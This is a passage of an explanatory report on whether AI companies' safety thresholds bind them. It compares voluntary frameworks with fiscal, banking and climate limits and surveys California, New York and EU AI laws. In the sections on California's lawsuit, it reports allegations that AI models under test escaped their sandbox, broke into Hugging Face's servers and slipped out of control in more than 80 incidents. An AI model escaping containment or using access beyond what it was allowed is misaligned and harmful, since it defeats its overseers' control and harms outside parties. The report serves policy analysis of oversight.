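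More pressure may also lead companies to drop their targets. In countries that require environmental disclosure, 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. These countries differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits what the cost model would predict if breaking a promise became more damaging and rewriting it did not.

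The same companies take some other numerical targets, such as those for earnings, much more seriously than their emissions targets. When a company misses its earnings target, its share price tends to fall, its chief executive may lose a bonus or a job, and the press notices. Earnings accounting also has established standards and enforcement, while those for emissions were still developing. Since both targets are numerical, having a number can't explain the difference in how companies treat them.

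### Where a limit worked

American states provide a more encouraging example. Many require a balanced budget, which amounts to a numerical limit of zero on the deficit. von Hagen and Wolff describe a 1996 study in which Bohn and Inman compared these requirements in 47 states. The only rules that significantly improved the balance of a state's general fund, its main account for everyday spending, were those written into the state's constitution rather than an ordinary law and enforced by a supreme court with judges elected by voters. Rules enforced by courts with politically appointed judges had no significant effect.

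Governors and legislators could not choose these judges, and in nearly every state they need the voters' approval to amend the constitution. Because the result comes from comparing states rather than from an experiment, it may reflect voters who dislike debt both adopting strict rules and electing careful politicians. Still, similar limits had different effects depending on who enforced them.

Even strict limits did not stop all evasion. Other research that von Hagen and Wolff cite found that states and cities with debt limits borrowed more through public authorities that the limits did not cover, and that restricting state borrowing shifted some of it to local governments.

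The table compares these limits with a voluntary frontier safety framework.

| Rule | Who measures | Who can punish a breach | Who can change the rule | Usual way to soften it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Auditors whom employers hire | City agency | City council | Deciding that the law does not apply, or withholding the audit |
| Bank capital | Banks, with models that supervisors approve | Supervisors | Regulators | Low estimates of risk |
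| EU deficit limit | Governments, with checks by Eurostat | Governments acting together | Governments acting together | Borrowing outside the deficit |
| Climate targets | The company | Investors, customers and the media | The company | Dropping the target |
| Constitutional balanced budget, elected court | State officials, open to challenge in court | The court | Usually voters | Borrowing outside the budget |
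| Voluntary frontier safety framework | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Staff, customers and the media | The company's board | Lenient determinations and rewriting |

Limits hold best when someone independent measures the result and the regulated party neither controls the penalty nor can easily change the rule. Meeting one of these conditions is not enough. In three cases, the regulated parties softened the rule through the part they still controlled. New York required independent auditors, but employers could decide that they didn't need one. Bank supervisors could impose penalties, but they relied on the banks' own estimates. European governments could not easily change the 3% limit, but they could decline to punish each other for exceeding it.

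An AI company could meet two of these conditions quite soon by giving an outside body the power to block a release and requiring that body's consent before weakening the text. Independent measurement would be harder. A court can add up a state's revenue and spending using settled accounting rules, but it would struggle to decide whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon.

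## Do laws and outside reviewers make thresholds binding?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own published framework. But the developer still writes the framework, so a legally binding threshold can still be lenient.

### What the laws require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, these companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. They must follow what they publish and may not mislead anyone about whether they have. They must also send the state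 regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

California's law requires developers to have capability thresholds but does not specify where to set them. A State Assembly committee added this requirement to the bill, and the final law has each developer describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving the government power to check their claims.

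New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

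The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must cover: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI put manipulation back on its list when it wrote a framework for regulators. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do and explain their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, but they still choose the levels themselves.

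| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Who chooses capability thresholds | Company | Company | Company, for four named risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
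| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Timetable | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

European fines can be much larger than SB 53's. A $1 million fine equals less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest that SB 53's main duties cover. A company with revenue of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million.

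### The one exact number

The compute thresholds are far more exact than any of the companies' capability thresholds. For most language models, a good estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. European law would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California's law would not cover it.

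Companies can argue about which operations to count, but they have much less room to argue than with a phrase like "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But the number of operations measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it, even though no one had broken, reinterpreted or rewritten the threshold.

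Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed an earlier Californian bill, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He signed SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened that bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

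Passing the compute threshold by itself also triggers very little. The developer must make promises about safety but decides what to promise.

### Washington's plans

Congress could still override the states. In June 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. A Senate draft would override them too, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A company's own thresholds would then matter less, because officials could stop a release that the company's framework allowed.

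The Justice Department has also gone to court to challenge Colorado's AI law, as has xAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In November, however, California was still working out how to implement SB 53, and Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with similar questions.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

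The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment at this level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

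OpenAI replied that the model needed these safeguards only if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. (Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so he has an interest in seeing the law enforced.)

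OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but it published that reading only when it released the model. The Midas Project argued that a company should clarify an unclear rule before releasing a model. This seems right, because a reading cannot have constrained a product if the company announces the reading only when it releases that product.

OpenAI's defence also depended on a judgement outsiders could not check. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and on internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project doubted the conclusion because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

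The case also shows how a law could discourage caution. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High. It applied the label anyway, which gave critics grounds to accuse it of breaking the law. A company that expects such accusations may stop applying the label when the evidence is uncertain. Regulators could reduce the problem by treating a precautionary label more leniently than a confirmed one, though companies would then have a reason to avoid confirming that a model had reached the threshold.

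The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not bring its own case.

### California sues under older laws

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs that they had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

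SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, in which AI models broke into another company's servers. According to KQED, the law generally requires companies to report an incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work isn't finished.

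The attorney general's powers of investigation may have revealed more than the reporting rules did. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

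The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. It could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and is asking for a court order to end them. Such an order could constrain the company more than any fine in SB 53.

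This lawsuit weakens the case for thresholds a little. The state says OpenAI misled people by promising that its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. That promise contains no capability threshold or number, but a court can still compare it with what happened. Private groups can use the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before the state sued, four nonprofits asked a court for an injunction against five AI developers.

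In August, OpenAI proposed that California's SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, should require developers to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI would not be able to remove a state requirement by editing its own framework.

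### Is a vague promise safer?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires very little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less, for example by replacing "We will not use this model widely until we have safeguards against misalignment", which the company could breach, with "We will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate", which it could almost never breach.

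The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a company has a 10% chance of wanting to break a promise, and that a regulator could prove the breach half the time if the promise is precise but only one time in 20 if it is vague. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the precise promise has an expected cost of $50,000 and the vague one $5,000. Few companies would rewrite a safety policy to save $45,000. With a European fine of €600 million, the expected costs are €30 million and €3 million, and saving €27 million would easily justify a rewrite.

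Raising the fine therefore makes companies more likely to keep a precise promise, but it also discourages them from making one. The European code addresses this by requiring signatories to include measurable tiers. The Commission can also demand more safeguards if it has serious concerns about a model, even if the company has fully followed its own written commitments. California's lawmakers mostly let companies decide where to set their thresholds and what counts as an adequate response.

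Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its scaling policy, which it describes as a "voluntary framework". Comparing the two offers a partial test of whether fear of liability is the main influence on their wording. If it is, the legal document should promise less than the scaling policy.

The legal document covers more risks than Anthropic's voluntary policy. As published, it includes cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which now has a threshold in the voluntary policy. The two also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. The voluntary policy uses the word for harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that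 killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the law, but perhaps not under the policy.

But the law requires that scope, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would choose. The incentive to be vague should appear in the parts that the law leaves open, such as what the company must do once a model crosses a threshold. Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework may matter more than the wording, because California probably can't penalise Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The company could still face legal trouble for misleading people about that policy, but not simply for failing to follow it.

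The dates don't fit well with the idea that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 because SB 53 had made such promises dangerous. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the new policy a year earlier, months before Newsom signed the law, and Anthropic had already written a separate document for California.

OpenAI also has a separate framework for regulators. This could affect any legal dispute over Astra, because the instruction to halt development at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework. In February, the Midas Project treated that document as the one OpenAI had to obey. If a court looked only at the regulatory document, OpenAI's interpretation of "halt" might have no consequences under SB 53. Making every published safety commitment enforceable would be a simple remedy, but it would give companies a reason to publish fewer.

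### What outside reviewers can see and do

An outside reviewer can check a company's judgement even where no law applies. But Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only when a model is past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trustees judge whether the omissions are serious enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". The trustees can also request a review at any time, so the trigger is broader than when Williams and Freund wrote.

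In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI-research threshold, although it did not think its newest released model had crossed it. The announcement exposed a gap in this arrangement, because the policy requires a review when a *model* crosses the threshold. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without any model triggering a review. It may commission one anyway, but the text does not clearly require it to.

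The rules for the review itself are better. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody involved in the review can be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and comment on its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions. Anthropic is not allowed to stop them from publishing criticism, though they must keep confidential information private. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's lighter review in August.

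Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trustees. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, then asks for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer may therefore find a serious error only after the company has acted. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote every report on time without assessing whether the reports were correct.

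Government institutes have had more expertise than most outside reviewers but no more authority. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI safety institute test major models before and after release, and its British counterpart has tested their models too. These agreements were voluntary, and neither institute could use them to prevent a release. The Senate draft would give the federal government the power to block a model.

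Rating organisations work mostly from published documents and companies' answers to their questions. They can notice a change even when no law forbids it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, but none of the four had to respond to the finding.

| Outsider | What it can see | What it can compel |
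|---|---|---|
| Rating organisations | Published documents and companies' answers | Nothing |
| METR and government institutes, by agreement | Whatever models and reports the company shares | Nothing |
| Formal reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Report | A nearly complete report | Nothing, but it can publish its disagreement |
| California's attorney general | Documents obtained by subpoena | Penalties through the courts, and court orders under older laws |
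| European Commission | Documents and the models themselves | Fines, further safeguards or withdrawal of a model |

### Outside checks on ethics principles

Companies' ethics principles have had outside reviewers too. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced soon afterwards that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. It paused the plan after strong criticism, and nine board members resigned, which was the only way they could embarrass the company.

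Regulators could also enforce some general promises. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2014 it charged Snapchat with misleading users by telling them that messages would disappear, when recipients could easily save them. Snapchat's promise contained no number, but it was clear enough to check. A promise to respect users' privacy, or Google's promise to avoid unfair bias, would have been much harder to enforce.

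A capability threshold gives reviewers a narrower question than Axon's board had. When the board objected to armed drones, Axon could simply disagree that they were a bad idea. METR could use Anthropic's own figures to calculate how close its models were to a threshold Anthropic had defined, and could say that they had plausibly crossed it. But METR had no more power to make Anthropic act on its conclusion than the board had over Axon.
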